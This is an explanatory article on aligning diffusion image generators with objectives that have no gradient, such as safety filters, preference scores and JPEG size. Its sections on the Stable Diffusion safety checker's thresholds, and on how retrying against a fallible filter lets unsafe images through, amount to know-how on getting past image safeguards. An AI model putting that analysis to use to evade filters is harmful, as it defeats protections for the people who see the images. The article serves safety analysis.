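# Aligning Diffusion Models with Objectives That Have No Usable Gradient

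## How a diffusion model produces a sample and how it is usually steered

A diffusion model generates an image, a video clip or a molecule by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The idea dates from 2015, and since 2022 it has reached a wide public through image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Training on a large collection of pictures teaches the model what pictures look like in general, but little about what a particular user wants from a picture, such as that it passes a safety filter or that people like it. Alignment means getting samples to meet objectives like these.

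The usual way to steer a diffusion model is to express the objective as a number, called the reward, and follow its gradient, which gives the direction to change an unfinished sample to increase the reward. Many objectives have no usable gradient. A safety filter may return only pass or fail, and a commercial generator may return a finished image without exposing the steps that produced it. Gradient-free methods use reward values or choices without differentiating the reward. What they can do depends on which parts of the sampling process they can access.

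### From noise to image

Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling real images. They take an image x₀, mix in a known amount of Gaussian noise ε (independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve), and train a neural network to predict the noise from the mixture:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ sets how much of the image remains in the mixture at noise level t. The mixture is almost pure noise when αₜ is near 0 and almost clean when αₜ is near 1.

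Sampling runs the other way. As Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe it, the sampler draws pure noise and then produces a slightly less noisy version again and again until a finished sample x₀ remains. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write a single step as a sum of three terms:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · (fresh noise)

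Here ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise in xₜ. Subtracting it from xₜ and rescaling gives the clean estimate x̂₀, a guess at the finished sample that some methods score long before generation ends. The second term adds back part of the predicted noise, so that the result is about as noisy as the inputs the network was trained on for the next step. Jumping straight to x̂₀ early on would be much faster but would give a blurry image, because the clean estimate is then roughly an average over all the images that could lie under the noise. The early sampling method took around 1,000 steps. Song and colleagues got good images 10 to 50 times faster by skipping most of them.

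A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network takes as input at every step. Most generators then strengthen the prompt's effect with a method from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They make one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, then push the result further in the direction from the second to the first. This needs no gradient and no separate model to judge the image, but it can enforce only the kinds of condition the network was trained on, which do not include passing a safety filter added afterwards.

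Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture, an array of 4×64×64 numbers, which a decoder expands to 512×512 pixels at the end. Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models and use a network that predicts a velocity from noise towards data. For present purposes the two behave alike, since both turn noise and a prompt into a sample.

### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

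The user can choose the value of σₜ in the third term. Setting σₜ = 0 removes the fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. This deterministic sampler is called DDIM. With a larger σₜ, the sampler adds new random noise at every step, so the same starting noise leads to a different image each time. Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network works with both samplers.

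*Are we really tilting?* (2026) explains that, for flow models, a stochastic sampler with the right correction term has the same distribution as the deterministic one at every moment of the process. Switching between them changes which noise leads to which image, but not the range of images or how often each appears. This is exact only for infinitely small steps. Real samplers take perhaps 50 steps, so the distributions match only approximately.

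Either way, the whole procedure is a function:

x = M(z, prompt)

For a deterministic sampler, z is the starting noise. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also includes in z all the noise that a stochastic sampler adds later. With 50 steps, z then contains about 50 times as many numbers, which gives finer control over the image but a far larger space to search. If z includes only the starting noise of a stochastic sampler, the same z can score well on one run and badly on the next.

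The starting noise is worth controlling because it affects major features of the image as well as incidental detail. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that, across prompts, some starting points consistently give greyscale images, while others tend to put a white sky at the top or a border around the picture.

### The target: more reward, same model

Write r(x) for the reward of a sample x. Simply maximising r is a poor aim, since the highest-scoring array of pixels may not look like a picture at all. The standard aim adds a penalty for leaving the original model behind. If p is the distribution of samples from the original model, one looks for the distribution q that maximises

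(average of r under q) − λ · KL(q‖p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p and is zero only when the two agree. The number λ sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, take as the common target of nearly all steering methods:

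p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)

To prove this, let C be the constant that makes p* add up to one. Substituting p* into the expression above turns it into λ·log C − λ·KL(q‖p*). Since the divergence cannot be negative, the best q is p*.

The target keeps the original model's samples but changes how often each appears. If the original model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 2, then at λ = 1 the higher-reward image is e², or about 7, times as likely as the other under the target. At λ = 0.2 it is about 22,000 times as likely. An image that the original model never produces still has probability zero, whatever its reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in a safety check, then as λ approaches zero the target approaches the original model restricted to samples that pass, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

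Nobody can sample from p* directly, because computing C means averaging over every image the model could make. Fine-tuning is one way to approach p*. It changes the network's weights so that ordinary sampling yields higher rewards, but it needs access to those weights and, as Tang and colleagues point out, a new round of training for each new reward. The methods covered here therefore leave the model unchanged and work at generation time.

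Uehara and colleagues also describe perfect steering at generation time. At each step, the sampler should favour a candidate xₜ₋₁ according to the rewards of the finished samples it would lead to, weighted by the same exponential. If the sampler does this from the first draw of noise through the last step, the finished samples follow p* exactly. However, it would need to know those rewards before the samples are finished, and practical methods differ mostly in how they estimate them.

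### Steering by gradient

Classifier guidance, from Dhariwal and Nichol, is the model for most gradient-based steering. Suppose the objective is that the image belongs to a class y, such as "goldfish", and that a classifier gives the probability p(y|xₜ) that the noisy image xₜ belongs to it. An ordinary stochastic step draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The guided step moves the mean:

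xₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y|xₜ), Σ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ, and s is a strength that the user picks. The shift arises because each step is small enough that the classifier's log-probability is nearly linear over it, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves the Gaussian without changing its shape. Raising s gives images that fit the class better but vary less.

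The formula requires the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the noisy, half-finished sample. Ordinary image classifiers work poorly on noisy inputs, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy images. If a reward only makes sense for finished images, one can apply it to the denoising network's estimate of the clean image. The gradient then has to pass back through both the reward and the network.

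Tang and colleagues go further and adjust the noise itself, using gradient ascent on r(M(z)). Computing this gradient means differentiating through every step of generation, so the software must store or recompute the whole path from noise to image. Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) count the memory and computing time this takes among the method's main drawbacks in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*.

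Gradient-based reward guidance still requires a lot of computation. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) describes current methods as passing derivatives through the entire generator at every step. Its method stops the backward pass at the attention scores of one block of the network. On two FLUX.2-klein image models, it took 30–65% less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based methods it was compared with. This reduces the computation needed for the gradient, but the method still needs a reward that has a gradient.

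Using a gradient can also be risky when one is available. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* observes that one can read classifier guidance as an adversarial attack on the classifier, a search for changes that raise its confidence whether or not they improve the image. Gradient-free methods have the same problem, because they also optimize the score an image receives.

### The noise shell

One can search over the noise z without a gradient by changing it, computing the reward, and keeping the changes that help. This is hard because most changes one might think of move z out of the region where the model works.

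Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 4×64×64 = 16,384 random numbers. Each has an average square of 1, so the vector they form has a squared length of about 16,384 and a length of about 128. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of this length as about 0.5, which puts almost every draw between 126 and 130. Practically all starting noise therefore lies in a thin spherical layer, the noise shell. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but there is so much more volume around distance 128 than near zero that a random draw practically never lands near zero. The shell is larger for models that start from more numbers. SDXL-Lightning, which Schweiger and colleagues used, starts from 65,536, so its noise vectors have length close to 256.

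The network has seen only noise from the shell during training, so it handles noise of other lengths poorly. Samuel and colleagues kept the direction of a noise vector fixed and changed its length, and the images got worse as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. They also took pairs of real photographs of the same class, computed the noise vectors that would regenerate them, and generated new images from points in between. The midpoint of a straight line between two independent noise vectors has a length of only about 91, and a pretrained classifier recognised the right class in 0% of the images generated from points on the straight line. The figure rose to 30% for points along an arc and 52% for points along a path that the researchers optimised to stay near the usual length.

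Staying on the shell is best treated as a minimum requirement for a search, because a vector of the right length can still produce a bad image. When Samuel and colleagues averaged several noise vectors and stretched the average back to the right length, accuracy rose from 0% to only 28%. A vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has length 128 but looks nothing like noise. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) also found starting vectors that pass standard statistical tests for Gaussian noise and still produce distorted images. These vectors form connected regions rather than isolated points.

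### What the user can get at

Users' access to this machinery ranges from a "generate" button on a web page to a full copy of the model.

| The user controls | This makes it possible to |
|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | Keep or discard a sample and ask for another |
| The prompt | Reword the request after seeing the result |
| A seed | Repeat a sample, or draw a fresh one at random |
| The noise vector | Change the starting noise slightly and compare |
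| Each denoising step | Score half-finished samples, drop some and continue others |
| The weights | Differentiate M, or fine-tune the model |

A seed is a whole number that sets a random number generator, which then produces the noise vector. Runware's *Seed*, the documentation of a commercial generation service, says that the same seed and settings will produce identical output, but Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the open-source Diffusers library, warns that results can vary with hardware even when the seed is the same. A seed selects a noise vector but gives no way to adjust it. Seeds 1000 and 1001 are consecutive numbers, but their noise vectors are as unrelated as any two random draws, about 181 apart on a shell of radius 128. Because a good result from one seed doesn't help predict the result from the next, a user who can only change the seed can try many and keep the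 good ones, but cannot gradually improve on any of them.

Open software removes the restriction. Hugging Face's *Stable diffusion pipelines* documents an input called "latents", through which the user can supply the noise vector, and a default setting of zero for the fresh noise in DDIM. Schweiger and colleagues assume this access when they call a method "black-box". Their search chooses the starting noise freely but does not use the generator's internals. Many commercial services give users less access than that, so a method described as black-box may be useless on them.

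The model's weights are enough to compute the derivative of M, but the gradient of r(M(z)) also requires the derivative of r. Whether that derivative is available depends on the filter, rater or program that does the scoring.

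## Why safety filters, preference scores and file sizes give no usable gradient

To steer the starting noise by gradient, one needs to know how the reward r(M(z)) changes when the noise z changes. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

gradient of r(M(z)) with respect to z = J(z)ᵀ · ∇r(x), where x = M(z)

The factor ∇r(x) lists how the reward changes with each pixel value of the finished image. J(z), the Jacobian of the generator, is a table of how each pixel value changes with each number in the noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the table would have almost 13 billion entries (786,432 pixel values times 16,384 noise numbers). As Tang and colleagues note, software can compute the product without building the table, by working backwards from the reward through the generator, which is called backpropagation.

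A usable gradient requires both factors. If ∇r is zero, the product is zero whatever the generator does. If J is unavailable, a user may know how the pixels should change but not how to change the noise to get that result. The reward may be a step function, the judge may return only a verdict, the generator may be closed, or backpropagation may need too much compute or memory. Even when both factors are available, following their product sometimes makes the images worse.

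### Rewards with steps in them

The Stable Diffusion safety checker runs after generation and blocks images it classifies as unfit for general viewing. In the code published by Hugging Face (2023), the checker passes the image through CLIP, an open model that turns images and text into vectors, so that the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. It then computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each of 17 stored vectors, which represent forbidden concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The checker subtracts each concept's threshold from its similarity and rounds the result to three decimals. It blocks the image if any of the 17 results is above zero.

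Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. Exceeding one of their thresholds does not block the image but adds 0.01 to the scores that follow, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contribution to the model's documentation, natolambert describes the thresholds as hand-engineered and the concepts as deliberately hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

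As a reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a block, this is

r(x) = 1 if sₖ(x) − tₖ + a ≤ 0 for every concept k, and 0 otherwise

where sₖ is the similarity, tₖ the threshold, and a is 0 or 0.01. The formula leaves out the rounding.

Suppose an image scores 0.31 on one concept whose threshold is 0.30, and well below the thresholds for all the others. The checker blocks it, so the reward is 0. If a small change to the noise lowers the score to 0.308 or raises it to 0.312, the checker still blocks the image and the reward is still 0. The slope of the reward is zero in both directions, so it doesn't show that lowering the score is an improvement. The reward changes only when the score falls to about 0.300 (or about 0.290 if the image has also triggered a special-care concept), and it has no derivative there because it jumps.

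The code cuts off the gradient in other ways too. It switches off the recording that backpropagation needs, and it returns only the yes-or-no answers, not the scores used to compute them. Another version of the routine in the same file also replaces a blocked image with a black one. Everything up to the rounding is an ordinary neural network followed by a subtraction, so someone with a copy of the checker could expose the scores and differentiate those, but this isn't possible through a website that runs the checker on its own servers. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, avoided using the checker as a measuring tool because of its high false positive rate.

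Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced the size of an image after JPEG compression as a test objective for diffusion models in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that users can't ask for a small file in a prompt, because captions rarely mention file size, but that file size is easy to measure. They fixed the resolution at 512×512, so only the picture's content affects the file size, and set two tasks, minimizing file size and maximizing it.

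JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients. It divides each coefficient by a fixed step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers with codes of varying length. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 12.3 becomes 1.23, which rounds to 1. If the coefficient rises to 14, the result still rounds to 1 and the file is identical. The stored number becomes 2 only when the coefficient rises above 15. Even when the stored number changes, the file size may not, since JPEG generally uses as many bits for a 3 as for a 2. So the derivative of the file size is zero almost everywhere, as it is for the safety checker.

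JPEG size and a pass-or-fail filter respond differently to larger changes, though. A 512×512 image has 262,144 coefficients in its brightness channel alone, and any visible change will move many of them across a rounding boundary. Two images will usually differ in size by at least a few bytes, so a search can prefer the smaller, but a filter gives all blocked images the same verdict, however different they are. JPEG size is therefore a much easier objective for a gradient-free method.

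One can also replace the objective with a smooth one. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) rewrote JPEG compression and decompression in software that supports derivatives. Their reward was the negative squared difference between an image and its compressed copy, at a fixed compression ratio of 4. This measures how much compression damages the image, which is related to file size but not the same. As intended, the fine-tuned model produced simple pictures with single-colour backgrounds. With the sign reversed it produced busy textures, and with too much optimization it produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

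Clark and colleagues argue from cases like this that many rewards are already differentiable or have a close substitute that is, and that methods that ignore the gradient throw information away. Their method raised a learned aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues, which uses only reward values. But the argument depends on how good the substitute is. JPEG has a good one because the algorithm is public and short. There is no comparable public algorithm to rewrite for a hidden filter or a human rater, so a substitute has to be learned from examples of their verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

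### Judges that return only a verdict

A person who looks at two images and picks the left one has not computed a function that anyone could differentiate. The choice may not even come with a number attached. The usual way to connect choices to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, use for objectives without a gradient:

probability of preferring image a to image b = σ(r(a) − r(b))

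where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. With enough recorded choices, one can train a neural network to supply the r in this formula, and that network will have a gradient. It is the gradient of an imitation of the raters.

Most simulators also return a result without a derivative. For example, a program may run a robot's planned movement and report only whether the robot fell over. Tang and colleagues name simulation and online services as the two main reasons for a missing reward gradient. When a company sells online access to a large scoring network, the derivative exists in principle, but the customer receives only the score, or perhaps only "accepted" or "rejected".

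Even an open model may give no usable gradient if the reward depends on text it generates. Black and colleagues built a reward from LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They gave it a generated image, asked what was happening in it, and measured how well the description matched the original prompt. A slightly better image often yields exactly the same description, so the reward changes in steps. Using the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, such as "yes", avoids this because the probability varies smoothly with the pixels. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and computing the derivative requires its weights.

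### Closed generators

A closed generator removes the other factor. Suppose a user runs a smooth reward on their own computer and gets images from a commercial service. The user can compute ∇r(x), the direction in which every pixel should move, but the service accepts only a prompt and perhaps a seed, and the user can't backpropagate the pixel gradient to either. The user could add the gradient directly to the finished image, but this is mostly useless because it tends to raise the score through faint patterns that leave the content unchanged.

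Prompts would be hard to optimize with gradients even with full access, because they consist of words, and no word lies a tenth of the way from "dog" to "wolf". The text embedding, the array of numbers that the text encoder makes from the prompt, does vary continuously. Users can adjust it in an open generator but not through a service that accepts only text.

A commercial image service with a built-in filter typically hides both the generator and the filter's score, and it turns the result into either a picture or a refusal. Removing only one of these obstacles would not give the user a gradient.

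### Going back through every step

With an open generator and a smooth reward, the gradient exists, but computing it can take a lot of memory. Storing the whole path from noise to image means keeping the intermediate results of 50 runs of the denoising network, or 100 with classifier-free guidance.

The standard way to reduce memory use is gradient checkpointing. Clark and colleagues store only the noisy image at the start of each step and recompute everything else when the backward pass reaches that step. Fifty such images in Stable Diffusion's compressed format take up about 3 megabytes, so the memory needed falls to roughly that of a single step. The recomputation takes time. When Clark and colleagues optimised the starting noise this way with 20 gradient updates, generation became about 60 times slower, or about three ordinary generations per update. Tang and colleagues used checkpointing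 to keep their own noise optimisation under 15 GB, which fits on one consumer graphics card. Memory is therefore an inconvenience more than a barrier for a model as small as Stable Diffusion 1.5. It becomes a more serious problem with larger models, and it rules out backpropagation on hardware that can only just run the model forwards.

A long chain can also spoil the gradient itself. The derivative of the whole process is a product of the derivatives of its steps, and products of many factors easily become enormous. Clark and colleagues saw this when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a preference score. They compared backpropagation through all 50 steps with versions that stop early and treat the first part of the process as fixed:

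| Steps differentiated | Average preference score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

The complete gradient did worst of the five. Limiting its size helped, but did not make up the whole difference. Stopping backpropagation early works for fine-tuning because the network's weights act at every step, so the last step alone gives some indication of how to change them. It does not work for the starting noise, which enters only at the first step, because stopping before reaching that step removes the derivative with respect to the noise. A method that adjusts this noise by exact gradient therefore has to backpropagate through every step.

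### When the gradient points to bad images

The remaining problem is that following a gradient raises the score whether or not the image improves. A scoring network has learned from ordinary pictures, so its scores for strange ones mean little, yet gradient ascent moves towards strange pictures if they score higher. Zhai and colleagues describe the typical outcome as oversaturated, high-contrast images that drift away from the prompt. In one example, the prompt asked for a fly, and the final image had a high aesthetic score but contained no fly.

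Gradient-free methods share this weakness, but gradient-based methods exploit a score's flaws in fewer steps. Best-of-N generates N samples independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. Zhai and colleagues argue that it is less exposed because it only picks from images the original model would have made anyway. For the same reason, it rarely finds a high-scoring image if the model seldom makes one.

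### Preference scores do have gradients

Studies of gradient-free methods often use learned preference scores as their test objectives, which can give the impression that these scores cannot be differentiated. They can. Four of them come up again and again:

- The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without looking at the prompt. It is a small model on top of CLIP, and Black and colleagues give its training data as 176,000 human ratings. The images with the highest ratings were mostly artworks.
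- ImageReward rates an image together with its prompt, and its developers trained it on human preferences.
- HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, is a CLIP-type model. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's choices between two images for the same prompt, using images from many different generators.
- PickScore starts from the same kind of model as HPSv2, but the choices came from users of a web app who were rating images they had generated themselves.

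All four are neural networks that output a single number, and backpropagating through them is routine for anyone who has the weights on their own computer. Clark and colleagues did it with the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, and so did Tang and colleagues. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a group of methods that use a differentiable reward without training the generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists both picking the best of several finished images, which needs only the scores, and adjusting the noise or the unfinished image, which uses the gradient.

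Gradients help a lot when they are available. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Tang and colleagues used gradient ascent on the noise to raise the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 8.59 within minutes per image. Ten minutes of best-of-N reached 6.53. Some of that lead may come from images that score well but omit the subject of the prompt, but gradient ascent is still faster.

Researchers test gradient-free methods on these scores mostly because the scores are free, fast and familiar. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues treated the aesthetic predictor as if it sat behind a paid service that returned only a number. Schweiger and colleagues used ImageReward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor in their black-box search. Such experiments are a fair test of how well a method works without derivatives, but they don't show that the objective required a gradient-free method. A user with open weights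 and enough memory therefore has reason to ask how a gradient-based method would have done on the same task.

### Steering by a safety score

Safety objectives can also have usable gradients if one uses the score before thresholding. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) steers generation with a safety function g that returns a number. For nudity, g is minus the sum of the confidences that NudeNet, an open detector, assigns to the boxes it draws around exposed body parts. For violence, g is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence. For removing an artist's style, g is the image's similarity to the word "art" minus its similarity to the artist's name.

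At a denoising step, the method computes the clean estimate x̂₀ from the noisy image xₜ and the text embedding c, applies g to it, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises g:

c ← c + ρ · (gradient of g(x̂₀) with respect to c)

ρ sets the strength of the update. The sampler then takes its step with the new embedding. The backward pass goes through the safety function and one run of the denoising network, which avoids the long chain of sampling steps. To save time, the method skips the update when the estimated image already looks safe enough, and the user can restrict updates to a fraction of the steps.

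Na and colleagues also tried moving the noisy image directly, and they use a two-dimensional example to explain why they prefer moving the embedding. The "prompt" produces points scattered around (1, 0), and safety is greatest at (1, 2), so the correct safe distribution is a tighter cloud around (1, 1). If g is exactly proportional to the probability of being safe, moving the samples directly gives the right cloud. They then replaced g with a function that ranks all points in the same order but has a different shape. Direct guidance now landed further from the correct distribution, while guidance through the embedding stayed closer to it. A gradient depends on how steeply a score rises as well as on which image it ranks higher, and nobody designed a detector's confidences to have the right steepness. Moving the embedding reduces the problem because the model still has to produce an image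 that fits some nearby prompt.

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts that earlier researchers had built to get past safety measures. Na and colleagues also tested newer generators on 250 such prompts for violence. At the strongest of three settings, the share of images that GPT-4o classified as safe rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX, from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. These are the most convincing results because GPT-4o played no part in the steering. For nudity, the main measure was whether NudeNet detected any, but NudeNet was also the detector being optimised, so they added a check with a second classifier. On everyday prompts, the standard measure of image quality improved slightly and the match to the prompt fell slightly.

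The method mainly increases memory use. Generating four images at a time took 8.2 GB without the method and 45.4 GB with it, or 22.8 GB at half precision. Time per batch rose from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds at full precision, depending on how often the embedding was updated.

The violence experiment also shows how people work around a judge that provides no gradient. Na and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the results but steered by CLIP similarity because they could differentiate it. This requires an open generator and an open substitute whose scores roughly match the judge's verdicts. If they had only the Stable Diffusion checker's yes-or-no output, the update to the embedding would be zero at every step.

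## Generating again until a safety filter accepts

A user who can only generate samples from a model can still meet a pass-or-fail objective through rejection sampling. They generate a sample, run the safety filter on it, and try again until one passes. This works on any generator, even a closed one, as long as each try uses fresh noise. The accepted samples exactly follow the generator's distribution conditioned on passing the filter, which most methods with more access to the model only approximate. The weakness is that a sample can pass the filter and still be unsafe.

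### What retrying samples from

Let A be the acceptance rate, the probability that one draw for a given prompt passes the filter. The procedure returns a particular passing sample x on the first try with probability p(x). It returns x on the second try with probability (1 − A) · p(x), since the first try must have failed, and so on. Adding up all the tries gives

p(x) · (1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …) = p(x) / A

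Every passing sample becomes 1/A times as likely, and every blocked sample has probability zero. This distribution is the target p* for a pass-or-fail reward as λ approaches zero. If the model generates beaches twice as often as forests and the filter never blocks either, the accepted images will still contain about twice as many beaches as forests.

If a sample from the original model passes the filter with probability A, retrying until one passes makes each acceptable sample 1/A times as likely. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original model is therefore −log A, which is about 0.01 when A is 0.99 and 3.9 when A is 0.02. This is the smallest divergence possible for a distribution whose samples all pass.

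Getting an accepted sample takes 1/A evaluations on average, where A is the acceptance rate and an evaluation means generating and scoring one sample. When A is 0.9, that is about 1.1 evaluations, an increase hardly anyone would notice.

### Prompts that almost never pass

Acceptance rates differ between prompts, and averaging them hides the expensive ones. Suppose 90% of prompts pass with probability 0.99 and the other 10% with probability 0.02. The average acceptance rate is 0.893, which suggests 1.1 draws per request. But the easy prompts need 1.01 draws each and the hard ones need 50, so the true mean is

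0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

About 85% of the computation goes to a tenth of the prompts. The waiting time for a hard prompt also varies widely, and 13% of requests with hard prompts will still have no accepted image after 100 draws. The loop never ends if a prompt never produces a passing image. Retrying doesn't change a hard prompt's acceptance rate, but rewording the prompt can raise it.

A low acceptance rate can mean that the filter is wrongly blocking harmless images or that the prompt produces unsafe ones. In the second case, the few images that get through may also be unsafe.

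### What a fallible filter lets through

Suppose a share u of the images from a prompt are unsafe. The filter misses a share m of the unsafe images and wrongly blocks a share b of the safe ones. Then

unsafe share among accepted images = u·m / (u·m + (1 − u)·(1 − b))

If a filter has m = 5% and b = 10%, and a prompt yields 30% unsafe images, then out of 1,000 draws the filter accepts, on average, 15 of the 300 unsafe images and 630 of the 700 safe ones. About 2.3% of the accepted images are unsafe. If the prompt instead yields 99% unsafe images, the filter accepts 49.5 of the 990 unsafe images and 9 of the 10 safe ones. About 85% of the accepted images are then unsafe, although m and b are the same.

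The calculation is simpler in odds. This filter passes 5% of unsafe images and 90% of safe ones, so the odds that an accepted image is unsafe are the original odds divided by 18. Odds of 3 to 7 fall to 1 to 42, but odds of 99 to 1 only fall to 5.5 to 1.

More retries leave these shares unchanged, because every draw comes from the same distribution and faces the same filter, but they increase the number of requests that end with an image. With a single try, the 99% prompt gives the user an unsafe image 5% of the time and a refusal 94% of the time. With unlimited tries, the user is never refused and gets an unsafe image 85% of the time.

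Real prompts cover most of this range. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on data with different amounts of unsafe material. About 1% of images from ordinary prompts were unsafe, compared with 18–29% from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, found much higher rates when they tested their own prompts on five current open generators. Prompts for gore produced it 72–91% of the time, and prompts naming Doraemon, a cartoon character prohibited by the test policy, produced him 83–94% of the time. The rate was at most 3.2% for every group of harmless prompts. If 91% of generated images were unsafe, 36% of the images accepted by the filter in the example would still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues generated one image per prompt, so their rates are averages over a category, and individual prompts within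 it may well have higher rates.

### How often image classifiers err

The example's error rates are close to what a good classifier achieves under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on up to 50,000 outputs of Z-Image-Turbo, one of the five generators. The classifier missed 4.6% of unsafe images and blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. The training and test images came from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt, and another model labelled both sets, so error rates are likely to be higher elsewhere.

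Older filters do much worse. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three of them with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched the labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API on 89.2%. An agreement rate mixes misses with false blocks, so the formula cannot use it directly. But 59% is poor for a yes-or-no judgement, and many people have run the Stable Diffusion safety checker by default.

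Classifiers can also fail on harms they were not built to detect. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on images that are dangerous because of what they help someone do, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of hazardous procedures. The test set contained 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types. The last column below applies the formula to a prompt that yields 30% harmful images.

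| Classifier, given only the image | Harmful images missed | Harmless images blocked | Harmful share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 98.4% | 0% | 29.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 85.4% | 0% | 26.8% |
| ImageGuard | 79.6% | 1.0% | 25.6% |
| Shieldstral | 56.0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 37.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 checking separate conditions | 9.2% | 0% | 3.8% |

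ShieldGemma 2 blocked harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so generating again until it accepts an image would use more computation without making the accepted images safer. The first five rows are dedicated safety classifiers, several of them trained mainly for nudity, violence and similar content, and the test was hard for them. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of harmful images, and 43.0% when it was also given the prompt.

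The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own method. It breaks the judgement into conditions, such as whether the content is really harmful and whether the picture helps someone carry out the harm. It also checks for context that makes the image harmless. They designed it around the five harmful functions in their benchmark, so the test favoured it. Zero false blocks among 200 images is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

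Error rates depend heavily on the material and on the policy. Shieldstral blocked none of the harmless images above. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested it on posts from the social network Bluesky and reports that safety models of its type catch most violations and flag too much harmless material. The four classifiers that Friedrich and colleagues used rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same images unsafe. They still agreed on which generators were safer. That agreement is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to show someone a picture.

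An operator should therefore measure m and b on its own prompts, separately for each kind of harm. An overall figure can look good even when the filter misses nearly everything in one category.

### Filters outside and inside the generator

Commercial systems often screen both the prompt and the image. Wang and colleagues call this an outer guardrail and built one from a text classifier and an image classifier. On 10,000 prompts, many of them deliberately risky, the five generators produced safe images only 44–57% of the time without protection. With the outer guardrail, 97.0–98.8% of requests ended in a safe image or a refusal.

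Counting refusals as safe makes this method look better than it is for users. On Z-Image-Turbo, 1.8% of requests still produced an unsafe image and at most 51% produced a safe one, because the guardrail can block images but not repair them. So at least 3.4% of the images users received were unsafe.

The outer guardrail also interfered with 9.3–10.6% of harmless requests, those where both the prompt and the unfiltered image were safe. That figure excludes risky-sounding prompts that produced safe images. Among all requests whose image would have been safe, the text classifier flagged 35–47%. Retrying doesn't help with these, because the text classifier will reject the same prompt every time. Filtering only the finished images would recover many of them, but would also send more unsafe images to the image classifier.

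Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, InGuard, which works inside the generator. A small network grades the prompt using the embedding that the generator's text encoder has already computed. It refuses the worst prompts, and for moderately risky ones a second component weakens the unsafe concepts in the embedding. A third component checks the clean estimate about halfway through generation and stops the process if the estimate looks unsafe. Between 97.9% and 98.8% of requests ended safely, and InGuard disturbed only 2.6–4.5% of harmless ones.

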